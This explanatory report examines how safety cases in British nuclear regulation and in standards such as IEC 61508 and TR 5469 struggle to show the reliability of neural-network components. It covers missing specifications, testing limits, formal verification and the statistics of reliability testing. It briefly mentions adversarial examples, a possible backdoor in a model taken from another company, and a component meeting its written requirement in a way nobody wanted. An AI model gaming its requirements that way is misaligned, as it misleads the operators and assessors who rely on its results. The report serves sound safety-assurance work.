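# The safety of AI components in safety cases: why reliability is hard to show, and when to manage the consequences of failure instead

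## What is a safety case, and what does it ask of an AI component?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The operator of a nuclear site in Britain needs one by law, and railways, offshore platforms, chemical works and the armed forces use them too. In practice, a safety case is a hierarchy of documents covering what could go wrong, the equipment and procedures meant to prevent it, and the reasons to believe they will work.

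Operators in these industries now want to use artificial intelligence (AI), for instance to drive robots in places too radioactive for people. The AI component of such a system is the part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network, unlike a conventional controller, which follows rules that a programmer wrote. Developers can count how often the component is right on test data, but it is much harder to substantiate a claim about how often it will be right in service. Substantiating a claim means supporting it with enough evidence for a regulator or independent assessor to accept it. Nuclear regulators have described this difficulty in unusual detail, using the vocabulary of the safety case.

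### A crane over a waste silo

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites. ONR's *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), a talk to a robotics workshop in Manchester, works through an invented example. An old silo holds radioactive waste, and a driver above it lifts the waste out with a crane and grab. Hydrogen can build up in the silo. If the grab digs a crater in the waste, it may release a lot of hydrogen at once, and a fire could then breach the silo.

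The hydrogen is the hazard, meaning something that can do harm. Risk combines the chance of that harm with its severity. A safety function is what has to happen for safety, described without reference to the equipment that does it. In ONR's example, the safety function is to keep hydrogen from collecting and igniting, and three pieces of equipment serve it. Passive vents let the gas out. Argon is pumped in so that the hydrogen has no oxygen to burn with. The third is a trip system, a device that monitors one quantity and takes a fixed action when it passes a limit. Here, a small programmable controller tracks the grab's depth and stops it at a set point.

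The main claim of the safety case is that the operator has reduced the hydrogen risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It depends on narrower claims that enough independent barriers exist, that the quality of each matches its importance, and that each has a proper justification. The evidence consists of test records, design documents and failure analyses. The argument gives the reasons why the evidence is enough for the claim, for example why a clean set of tests by an independent team, on a device built to a recognised standard, is enough for a depth limiter. An inspector should be able to trace the main claim down to a particular test report.

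Those tests are enough partly because the safety case relies so little on the limiter. ONR's speakers put the vents, the simplest equipment, in Class 1, which is the highest grade. They put the argon in Class 2 and the limiter in Class 3, and noted that the limiter was the most complex of the three.

A well-structured safety case can still miss a hazard. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod crashed over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met hot pipework, killing fourteen servicemen. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed this hazard. His list of common failings in safety cases included excessive length, obscure language and "self-fulfilling prophesies". ONR was still trying to reduce length and obscurity in 2026, when its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* announced new guidance to make safety cases "a practical tool" for managing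 risk again.

### Probability of failure on demand

A demand is an occasion on which a component or safeguard has to act correctly. For the depth limiter, a demand arises each time the driver lowers the grab too far. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand in its real use. The number matters because it turns directly into a frequency of accidents:

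frequency of dangerous events = frequency of demands × pfd

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the driver goes too deep once a year and the limiter fails on one in fifty of those occasions. The grab then digs a crater about once every fifty years. If the argon is also missing one time in a hundred, a crater without argon occurs about once every 5,000 years. The 5,000-year figure holds only if the two safeguards fail independently. If a single power cut can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure, craters without argon will occur more often than that.

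IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four bands of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The table lists the SILs for low-demand use, where the system is called on no more than once a year, beside the ONR equipment classes with the same figures.

| Level | Average pfd | In words | ONR class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | fails on between 1 demand in 100 and 1 in 10 | Class 3 |
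| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | Class 2 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | Class 1 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Class 1 |

The match is only numerical, because an ONR class also governs how people design, maintain and inspect the equipment. Equipment that works continuously has no separate demands to count, so engineers use a failure rate per year or per hour. Many AI components work continuously, such as one that steers a robot all day.

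### How much safety is enough

British law requires the operator to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Outer limits also apply, and ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision of the guide that inspectors work from, keeps figures that British regulators have used for decades. A yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million for either.

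Operators usually make an ALARP argument by showing that they have followed established good practice and the relevant standards, as ONR explained in the 2018 talk. They rarely do it by adding up costs and benefits. *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, ONR and the Environment Agency's report on a trial they ran with industry in 2023, found little established good practice to judge AI against. An operator who wants to use AI therefore has to make a more basic argument, starting with what AI would do better than a conventional device.

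### The two legs

Unlike a relay, which fails because it wears out, software fails because someone left a flaw in it, and it will fail again whenever the same inputs and internal state recur. Engineers call such a flaw a systematic fault. Only the demands on the program occur by chance, so its probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends on both the flaw and the mix of demands. If the mix changes, the pfd can change even if the code stays the same.

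That makes a reliability figure for software hard to trust on its own, and ONR's inspectors have long wanted a justification in two parts. The first, production excellence, covers how the supplier made the system: accepted standards and design practice, a quality management system, and a test programme that exercises every function and traces back to the specification. In the second, independent confidence building, a team with no tie to the supplier checks the finished software, preferably by different methods from the supplier's, and reviews the specification, the production process and the tests. The team may also do its own statistical testing.

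For the silo's depth limiter, the first leg would be an audit trail through each stage of development. The second would include static analysis of the source code (examining the program without running it), independent tests that reveal no dangerous failures, and a study of how the hardware could fail. Both legs depend on a written specification and readable code, and a trained neural network has much less of either.

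The 2026 draft keeps the substance of the two legs but widens the heading from computer-based to programmable systems, to include programmable chips. It also says that if nobody can demonstrate the reliability of a single safety system, the designer may add a second one of a different kind and require less reliability from each, provided the two do not share systematic faults.

### The component and the whole system

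Suppose the silo's operator replaced the crane driver with a neural network that guided the grab using camera images. The network would be the AI component. The whole system would also include the crane, the limiter, the argon, the vents, the staff and their procedures. Adelard, a consultancy that specialises in safety cases, calls such a system AI-modulated and counts the training data and the organisation's governance as parts of it.

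The silo could still be safe even if the network sometimes dug too deep, but a component's own failure rate matters even when there are safeguards. If the network dug too deep every week, the limiter would fail to stop it about once a year on the made-up figures above, compared with once in fifty years for the human driver. The limiter would also no longer be in low-demand use.

Adelard built this distinction into a mock safety case for the 2023 trial. Its engineers looked for properties of the AI component that could affect the safety, security or environmental performance of the whole, and then argued that the operator had those effects under control. The top of the structure, in slightly simplified wording, runs as follows:

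- The system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound.
  - The requirements are sufficient: a system that met them would be acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound.
  - The system meets the requirements.
    - It meets them initially.
    - It will meet them in the future.

All of these claims are about the system, and a neural network's accuracy appears only lower down, as evidence. The same four lines beneath the top claim would suit a depth limiter, but they are easy to fill in for that device. Its main requirement is a depth in metres, a test on installation day shows that it stops the grab at that depth, and regular maintenance keeps it doing so.

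Each claim takes more work to support for the network. Someone has to define good digging in terms an assessor can check. The claim about the future is especially hard to support, because a trained model can become less accurate when its surroundings change, even if the model stays the same. For example, the waste near the bottom of the silo may look different from the waste at the top. Engineers call this drift. ONR and the Environment Agency reported a rule that anyone who moves an AI system to a new operation or phase should assume that its training data is no longer adequate.

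The amount of evidence a regulator will want depends on the component's role. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by ONR, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sorts AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how far the system acts without people. An AI tool that helps to design a safety system could do serious harm through an unnoticed error, but engineers have time to check its output before they use it. An AI algorithm that controls a reactor may leave no time for checking, in which case either the algorithm has to work or sturdier equipment has to contain its failures.

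Even a component far from any safety system can affect safety. The regulators imagine an AI system that studies maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips needlessly more often, each trip may shut down the reactor, and the reactor's protection system has to act more often. Accidents become more frequent because the protection system faces more demands, even though its pfd is unchanged.

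### Where the regulators stand

ONR and a skills body, the Advanced Nuclear Skills and Innovation Campus, convened a panel of experts on AI in March 2022. The panel thought people would learn more from specific uses than from general discussion, and chose two for a regulatory sandbox, an exercise in which companies and regulators work through a proposal together without a formal application. In one, AI would analyse plant data to support claims about the soundness of structures. In the other, it would control a robot inside a glovebox, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material. This was the 2023 trial for which Adelard wrote its mock case. One finding was that "substantiating the reliability of AI systems is difficult", so an operator needs another basis for establishing performance, such as meeting functional requirements.

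In April 2024, ONR published a policy paper (ONR, 2024) that related its approach to the five principles in the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the first of which is safety, security and robustness. The paper with the Canadian and American regulators followed in September. Adelard then wrote two research reports for ONR, both finalised in early 2026. One characterises the safety of AI technologies. The other, ONR's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), sets out a research programme. It describes AI technology as still immature and says that ONR and the nuclear sector could not do all the work themselves.

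None of these documents binds an operator. ONR and the Environment Agency describe the sandbox results as findings from two specific applications and "not formal regulatory positions". CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say that their joint paper represents neither requirements nor guidance, and that approval of an AI system by one of them would not commit the others. An operator can cite these papers only as informed opinion about what an inspector is likely to ask, though that is useful where standards are so thin.

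The guide that inspectors do use, the Safety Assessment Principles, has been under revision since 2025, when ONR (2025) expected to publish the new edition in summer 2026. ONR instead held a consultation from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and promised the final version for December (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). As of early December, it had not appeared.

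The consultation draft discusses AI in only one place, which covers the use of AI to write safety cases. Under the draft, the owner of the case should check that such material is fit for purpose and tell readers where AI had a substantial influence. (In its explanation of the draft, ONR (2026) mentions using AI, with human oversight, to help write the new principles.) The draft has no principle for AI components in the plant, so an inspector assessing one would rely on the general principles: a reliability claim should take account of novelty, operating experience and uncertainty, safety systems should avoid complexity, and programmable systems need good production and independent assessment. ONR reports that it has left room for a further revision and is working with the International Atomic Energy Agency and other national regulators on guidance for the safe use of AI.

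## Why do the usual ways of assuring software fall short for AI?

ONR's principles for programmable systems assume that engineers build software in the usual order. This order gives people confidence in software such as the silo's depth limiter. First, somebody writes down that the limiter has to stop the grab at six metres. A designer breaks this into steps: read the sensor on the cable, compare the reading with six, open a relay. A programmer writes code for each step. A reviewer can point to the line that makes the comparison and trace it back to the requirement. Testers try depths just above and just below six metres. If the grab runs on to 6.2 metres, an engineer finds the faulty line, corrects it and repeats any tests the correction could affect.

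To replace the crane driver with a neural network, developers would instead collect camera images of the waste, each paired with the movement a good driver chose. A training algorithm would then adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs came close to the drivers' choices. Engineers can check the program that runs the network as they would any other software. But the network's behaviour depends on the weights, perhaps millions of them, and nobody chose any of them individually.

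In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) argued that systems of this kind break the basic assumptions of safety engineering. They described traditional methods as needing a human operator who can take over, deterministic behaviour that makes the system testable, a well-defined operating context, and a complete and correct specification before operation starts. The lack of a specification is the most serious problem, because every later step depends on having one.

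### The missing specification

The rule "stop at six metres" defines what the limiter should do at any depth. Few AI tasks can be specified this way. The consultancy Adelard points out in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) that people usually use AI for tasks that need judgement, such as recognising objects, or for problems where nobody knows the best answer beforehand. If engineers could write a rule that gave the right output for every input, they could probably program it and would not need AI. Without such a rule, they also cannot list all the ways the component might fail.

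Developers instead write a short, general requirement, such as "identify the people in this image". They then assemble examples, which determine the system's behaviour. The training data is in effect the specification, but nobody can read a million images as a specification, and together the images may imply something the designer did not mean. Adelard gives the example of a network intended to find abnormalities in medical X-rays. If most of the positive cases came from one hospital, the network could learn to detect the hospital's name printed on the image, a rule that would fit the data but be useless anywhere else.

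The mix of examples matters as well as their content. Data that reflects normal operation contains few examples of leaks, sensor failures or accidents, which are often when people most need the component to work. Developers can add examples of leaks, as Adelard suggests, but then they have to justify using data that deliberately differs from the plant's normal operation.

Some AI tasks can still be specified in measurable terms. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, is a technical report from the two main international standards bodies. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 acknowledges that "detect all pedestrians" is hard to turn into a complete requirement, since it would have to cover a person in a wheelchair and countless other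 cases. It also notes that some industrial standards already define person detection measurably, for instance by requiring a certain number of pixels to return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever technology is used. An engineer can trace such a requirement because it narrows the task to what a sensor must register.

Rueß and Burton make a related distinction between difficulties that come from the task and difficulties that come from the technique. They use the term "semantic gap" for a mismatch between the function people intend and the one they manage to specify, and attribute it partly to complex, unpredictable surroundings. A programmer writing a pedestrian detector by hand would face that gap too. The difficulties in the next three steps come more from the learning itself.

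### From design to behaviour

In a conventional project, reviewers can trace each requirement to a design decision, then to code and a test. They can't do this for an AI component. They can examine the training data, the number of layers and the training procedure, but they won't find a weight or group of weights that represents a requirement such as "do not dig a crater". Adelard considers it often meaningless to blame a failure on a particular part of a model. Its engineers hesitate to use the word "fault", which suggests a flaw in something designed, and use "error" for any behaviour that departs from the design intent.

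Engineers can also no longer deal with hazards one at a time. In conventional safety software, they give each hazard its own protective measure, keep the measures from interfering with each other, and test them separately. Suppose the silo's developers add images of craters to the training data to deal with the hydrogen hazard, and images of the silo wall to prevent collisions. Training on both sets of images adjusts the same weights. TR 5469 explains that nobody can then test the effect of one set in isolation, and that adding data for one risk can disturb the protection against another.

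How much of this applies depends on the type of model. A decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, can be small enough for a person to read. TR 5469 allows engineers to treat a model much like conventional software if they can extract what it has learned and check it against their own knowledge. Adelard adds that more readable models may be less effective.

### Between the test points

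No tester can try every input, even for simple software. Testers therefore concentrate on boundary values, the points where behaviour should change. If the limiter lets the grab descend at 5.9 metres and stops it at 6.1, they can reasonably conclude that it will also let the grab descend at 3 metres, because they have seen the code and nothing in it would treat 3 metres differently from 5.9.

According to Adelard, this reasoning works only if the tester can find the boundaries and the behaviour between them is predictable. The first condition is hard to meet for the silo's network. Even a 640 by 480 pixel black-and-white image contains 307,200 brightness values, any of which may affect the output. Nobody can map the boundary between "dig here" and "do not dig here" in a space with 307,200 dimensions.

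The second condition can fail as well. Adelard reports defects far from any expected boundary. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered very slightly to change the output. The alteration can be too small for a person to see, and researchers have also produced the effect with stickers on real objects. These examples show that a correct output for one image is weak evidence about the output for an almost identical one. Because they are deliberate attacks, they do not show how often a network would go wrong by accident, though TR 5469 mentions hardware faults and noise as possible accidental causes.

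Measures of test coverage are also much less informative for AI. For ordinary software, testers can count how many lines and branches of the code their tests have run, and any branch they have not run shows a gap in the testing. A typical neural network has hardly any branches. It performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a test with a single image can run nearly all the code while leaving almost every possible behaviour untested.

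TR 5469 lists boundary-value testing as applicable to AI. The list covers elements that already comply with existing standards, and TR 5469 acknowledges that adequate coverage of the inputs can be difficult. This need not contradict Adelard, whose objection concerns what a tester may infer when a network passes boundary tests, rather than whether the tests can be run.

Each test needs a correct answer to compare the output with, and for most AI tasks a person has to supply it. This work limits how many tests developers can run, regardless of how many they would need to support a reliability figure. Developers often save labour by splitting one collection of data into training and test sets. A good score then shows that the model fits data of that kind. If the collection has no images of the waste at the bottom of the silo, both sets lack them, and the score does not reflect the omission.

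### Systematic failures, treated as random

A trained network with fixed weights fails systematically, like any other software. If an image makes it dig in the wrong place, the same image will make it do so again.

Developers fix a failure in conventional software by finding its cause and removing it. Nobody can describe the set of images that make a neural network fail, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat the network's failures as random. The only randomness is in which image the network receives next.

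Engineers developed the usual methods for random failures with parts that wear out in mind. A second relay adds protection because two relays from the same factory mostly fail at different times, whereas two copies of a neural network fail on the same image. Developers can train the second network on different data or in a different order, but according to Adelard the effect is unpredictable, and a mistake in the requirements or in the shared data would still affect both. The usual methods also trace how the failure of a part leads to the failure of the whole system, which engineers cannot yet do accurately for AI components because they don't know enough about how those components fail.

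Counting failures also requires someone to recognise them. An AI system that plans several moves ahead may begin with a move no driver would make and still finish the job well. Adelard warns that an observer may at first be unable to tell such a plan from a malfunction. A failure can also look like a success, when a component meets its written requirement in a way nobody wanted.

Random failures are assessed by their probability, but the nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC stated in 2024 that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component".

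### Correcting an error

Suppose tests show that the silo's network misjudges wet waste, so the developers add images of wet waste and retrain it. Training can shift any of the weights, so the network's behaviour on dry waste may change as well. Predicting such side effects is infeasible for all but the simplest models, according to Adelard, and even reordering the same training data can produce a significantly different model.

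Retraining a network can introduce new failures even when its overall score improves. Suppose the first version fails on 100 of 10,000 test images and the retrained version fails on 50. Those 50 might all be among the original 100, or they might all be images that the first version handled correctly. The earlier results apply only to the old network, so the team has to repeat the whole set of tests, whereas a conventional project would repeat only the affected ones. If the developers keep adjusting the network until it passes the same images, they also risk fitting it to those images, and they will need new ones to check whether this has happened.

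An operator who knows of an error must therefore choose between leaving it in place and giving up the evidence gathered so far. Drift or a new use can force the same choice. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a vision system trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building and then used in a safety-related equipment room. Adelard suggests that keeping a justification up to date may be feasible only for systems whose design and surroundings will change very little.

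All this assumes that the network stays fixed between updates. Some AI systems keep learning in service, which lets them adapt to slow changes. The operator of such a system would have to show that every change it could make to its own behaviour is safe. Adelard thinks this is probably infeasible in most cases and mainly discusses models that stop learning before deployment.

Continuous learning can also undermine the justification for other equipment. Wiggins and Hume, in *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, imagine a system that learns a pipeline's normal flow, pressure and temperature and optimises its running as conditions shift. This may change the number of demands on the pipeline's separate safety system, so any safety calculation that assumed a certain number would be valid only for a limited time.

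### What is left of the two legs

Under the UK's two-legged approach, production excellence depends on accepted good practice, which is still forming for AI. AI development is often experimental and varies with the algorithm and the data. Adelard expects any fixed description of it to become outdated quickly.

A mature standard would help less with AI than with conventional software, where good practice improves safety because each stage of the work catches mistakes from the stage before. A team can train a network carefully and document everything, yet be unable to check whether the trained network does what its designers intended. Evidence of good practice still has some value. Assessors can ask whether the data is relevant, trustworthy and sufficient. They can also ask for strict control over every version of the data, code and model, so that the team can reproduce the final system. Both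 become difficult if the developers started from another company's trained model, because they may not know what data went into it or whether it contains a backdoor, a hidden weakness that makes it misbehave in particular circumstances.

The second leg, independent confidence building, is also more limited for AI. An independent team can still analyse the source code and prove, for example, that the program will never crash, but such a program could cause a serious accident even while running without error. For the trained model itself, the team can often do little more than feed in inputs and look at the outputs.

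The two legs are supposed to provide different kinds of evidence, so that a weakness in one does not undermine the other. With an AI component, both depend heavily on data and test results. If the independent team draws its test images from the supplier's collection, it will share the supplier's blind spots.

Adelard concludes that, with current technology and for all but the simplest applications, the difficulties are "effectively insurmountable". It states in one part of its report that an AI component cannot feasibly achieve the reliability of conventional software, and in another that nobody can show that it has. The arguments support the second statement better than the first, because a network could be extremely reliable without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

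### What a proof can establish

The best answer to much of this is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Applied to a neural network, the proof has this form:

for every input x in a region R, the output f(x) satisfies a condition P

For example, R might be every image that differs from a given one by no more than one per cent in each pixel, and P might be that the network still classifies the image as "person". A successful proof shows that P holds for every input in R, even if R contains infinitely many, which no amount of testing can do.

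A tiny network shows how this works. It takes two readings, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and has two artificial neurons, which output zero whenever their sum would be negative:

- first neuron: max(0, a − b)
- second neuron: max(0, b − a)
- output: the sum of the two

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A quick method is to track the possible range of values through the network. Each neuron gives a value between 0 and 1, so this method puts the output between 0 and 2. That range is too wide to prove the claim because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 together, which cannot happen. We can prove it by splitting the problem into two cases that cover every possible pair of readings. If a is at least b, the second neuron gives zero and the output is a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, the output is b − a, which is also at most 1.

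The computation needed depends mainly on the number of cases. Each neuron of this kind can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Practical tools avoid most of these by splitting into cases only where the ranges are too loose. In 2017, a group at Stanford University proved properties of networks of that size, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. By the mid-2020s, tools could handle some networks with millions of weights, mostly for small regions around individual images. In 2024, TR 5469 said that some formal verification was possible but "hardly possible for the whole AI system" because of the size of the code.

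Better tools may overcome the problem of size, but somebody still has to write down R and P. This is manageable for collision avoidance, because an engineer can use quantities such as distance, angle and speed to state what the network should do when another aircraft is far away. With camera images, the network must recognise every person, but nobody can define the set of all images that contain one. Engineers can instead prove that small changes to a given image do not alter the network's answer. This shows only that the answer is stable, so if it was wrong for the original image, it will also be wrong for the slightly changed ones.

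Rueß and Burton's formula for automatic emergency braking has the same limitation. Let S be the set of known safe states of the car and its surroundings. Braking is safe if, whenever it starts from a state in S, it leads to another state in S. This is precise enough to verify, provided that someone has identified S correctly and that the car's sensors measure the state correctly. Where people can state such conditions, a proof is stronger evidence than any test result, but the proof cannot supply the conditions.

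### AI in the functional-safety standards

IEC 61508, the standard that defines the safety integrity levels, covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Its second edition dates from 2010. According to ISO/IEC, the mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

TR 5469 offers a way to sort the cases. It places each use of AI in one of three technology classes, according to how far engineers can assure it:

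- Class I: existing functional-safety standards are enough.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but extra methods can make up the difference.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods make up the difference.

Parts of the same component can fall into different classes. The code libraries that run a network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. The second scale, the usage level, describes what the AI does.

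| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works within a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works within a safety-related system without making decisions automatically, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety-related system, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Helps to develop a safety-related system, and the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically |
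| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing the number of demands |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because of sufficient separation and control |

A network that replaced the silo's depth limiter would be at level A1. One that replaced the crane driver would be at level C, because it would change how often the limiter had to act. TR 5469 records no known way to make a Class III component acceptable at any level from A1 to C. It also allows models to keep learning after deployment only at level D.

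The scheme is useful for sorting proposals, but it doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whether the extra methods are good enough. An engineer must already believe they are before placing a network in Class II, and an assessor will dispute this. In the talk *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Hume (2024), an engineer at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, observed that TR 5469 provides terminology and considerations but no rules for achieving integrity levels. He advised against combining an advanced technology class with an advanced usage level.

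ISO and IEC are preparing binding requirements in a series called TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series is needed because existing general standards do not cover AI comprehensively, and industries find it hard to adopt the technology without standards that do. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project notice for Part 1, announces requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a development tool. The examples are in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which was still a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

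IEC 61508 is also being revised, and according to IEC's summary of the changes, the third edition will clarify how the standard applies to AI. A draft published by BSI applies the standard directly to Class I technology, but to Class II only together with the extra requirements of TS 22440. The final text of Part 2, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, was ready for formal approval in May 2026, when Part 3 of TS 22440 was still a draft. At that point, an operator with a Class II component had a general standard from 2010 and a technical report without integrity rules, and had to persuade an inspector that the extra methods were sufficient.

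## How much testing would it take to put a number on AI reliability?

An operator could try to measure a component's reliability directly instead of arguing from its design. A tester gives the component a long series of demands, counts the failures and works out what probability of failure on demand (pfd) the count supports. The calculation does not depend on how the component works internally, so it applies to a neural network just as it does to a relay.

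### From clean tests to a number

Suppose the silo's network has a pfd of p, and each grab of waste counts as one demand. The network gets one grab right with probability 1 − p, and n independent grabs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100, the network has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 grabs without a failure, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that p is any lower. It has only a 5 per cent chance of getting 299 grabs in a row right.

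Testers therefore choose a small chance of being fooled, α, and run enough tests that a component with a pfd of p would be that unlikely to pass:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

For small p this gives n ≈ −ln(α)/p. With α at the usual 5 per cent, n is about 3/p, and that many failure-free tests support the claim that the pfd is at most p at 95 per cent confidence. The table applies this to the highest pfd that each safety integrity level (SIL) allows, although IEC 61508 requires much more than a test count to claim a SIL.

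| Level | Highest pfd allowed | Demands needed with no failure | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The last column adds the chance of exactly one failure, so the condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α. The tester has to decide beforehand whether to allow that failure. Someone who plans 3,000 demands, sees one failure and then carries on to 4,700 has given a bad component two chances to pass, which raises the chance of accepting it from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

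Good components can also fail the test. A network with a true pfd of 1 in 2,000, twice as good as SIL 3 requires, would complete 3,000 demands without a failure only about one time in five. For a 90 per cent chance of passing, a network would need a true pfd below 1 in 28,000. To pass, a component therefore usually has to be far more reliable than the figure its developers want to claim.

For equipment that works continuously, reliability is measured per hour rather than per demand. Civil aviation's best-known target is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets this target would take about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

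### Four conditions on the tests

The formula does not depend on how complicated the component is. A random sample of demands can support a pfd however many internal states the component has, just as a pollster can estimate a vote without interviewing every voter. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC argue that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of their safety, because the number of internal states multiplies. This is a good objection to any plan to test every state. With random sampling, complexity matters because it makes a fair sample harder to get. The formula holds only if the demands are independent, their mix matches real use, the tested version is the one that goes into service, and the tester can tell a right output from a wrong one.

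Keeping tests independent is mostly a matter of care. A camera taking 25 pictures a second produces 3,000 in two minutes, but nearly all of them show the same patch of waste, so the tester should count separate grabs instead of pictures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out what a cautious assessor can conclude when some dependence between tests may remain. In its driving example, confidence can eventually approach certainty after a few failures, because successes that follow a failure show that the outcome can change, whereas an unbroken run of successes might come from tests that merely repeat one another. Failures in a row call for more testing than the same number spread out.

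Retraining a network voids the evidence, so developers can freeze the network to keep the version fixed. They also have to watch for less obvious changes, such as quantisation, which participants in the 2023 nuclear sandbox mentioned. Engineers quantise a network by storing its weights with fewer digits, often to suit different hardware. This slightly changes the network's outputs, even without retraining.

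Judging the outputs is more difficult. Engineers call the judge, whether a person or a program, a test oracle. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, the tester needs twice as many demands. If it always misses one kind of failure, such as a crater hidden by the grab's shadow, no number of demands will reveal it. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an oracle that performed well on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, they consider that record worthless without further evidence, because it gives no information about the changed requirements.

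AI puts most strain on the requirement for a realistic mix. Suppose 99 per cent of the silo's waste is dry and the network fails on 1 dry grab in 10,000, but on 1 wet grab in 20. Its pfd is then

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006

or 6 in 10,000. Near the bottom of the silo, half the waste may be wet. The same network would then have a pfd of about 1 in 40, forty times worse. A depth limiter faces this problem too, but its input is a single depth reading, and an engineer can list most of what might affect it. Nobody can list everything that might change a camera image, and the tester may not know that wetness matters. Adelard left the frequency of failures out of a risk table in its route map for ONR for a related reason. It may be very hard to estimate how often a network will fail on inputs unlike its training data.

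### Why testing cannot reach a billion hours

Engineers debated how to show that ordinary software was reliable long before they debated it for neural networks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that a program met aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They did not think the target absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

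One possible shortcut is to correct each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from a command and control system tested this way. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later faults take longer to find and correcting them improves the program less.

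Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies of the system running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average to appear. They also extended the trend from an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program. To reach the target, the programmers would have had to remove 23, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

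Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run ten a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to about sixteen months. They doubted that this would help with real-time systems, partly because someone must check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. The need to check answers also limits how fast image networks can be tested.

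Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that testers could now simulate far more demands. They thought this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle were trustworthy. They also explained that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it, correcting readers who had credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. They reported that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, needed a pfd of 10⁻⁷, while that of the proposed UK EPR needed 10⁻⁹.

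IEC 61508 makes the same compromise. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for SIL 4, while acknowledging that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Testing therefore does not show that conventional software meets its strictest targets either. Its developers also rely on evidence about how the software was designed and produced, which neural networks mostly lack.

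### What prior evidence buys

The calculations so far leave out everything an assessor knew before testing, such as who built the component and how earlier models performed. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The assessor expresses an initial belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the test results.

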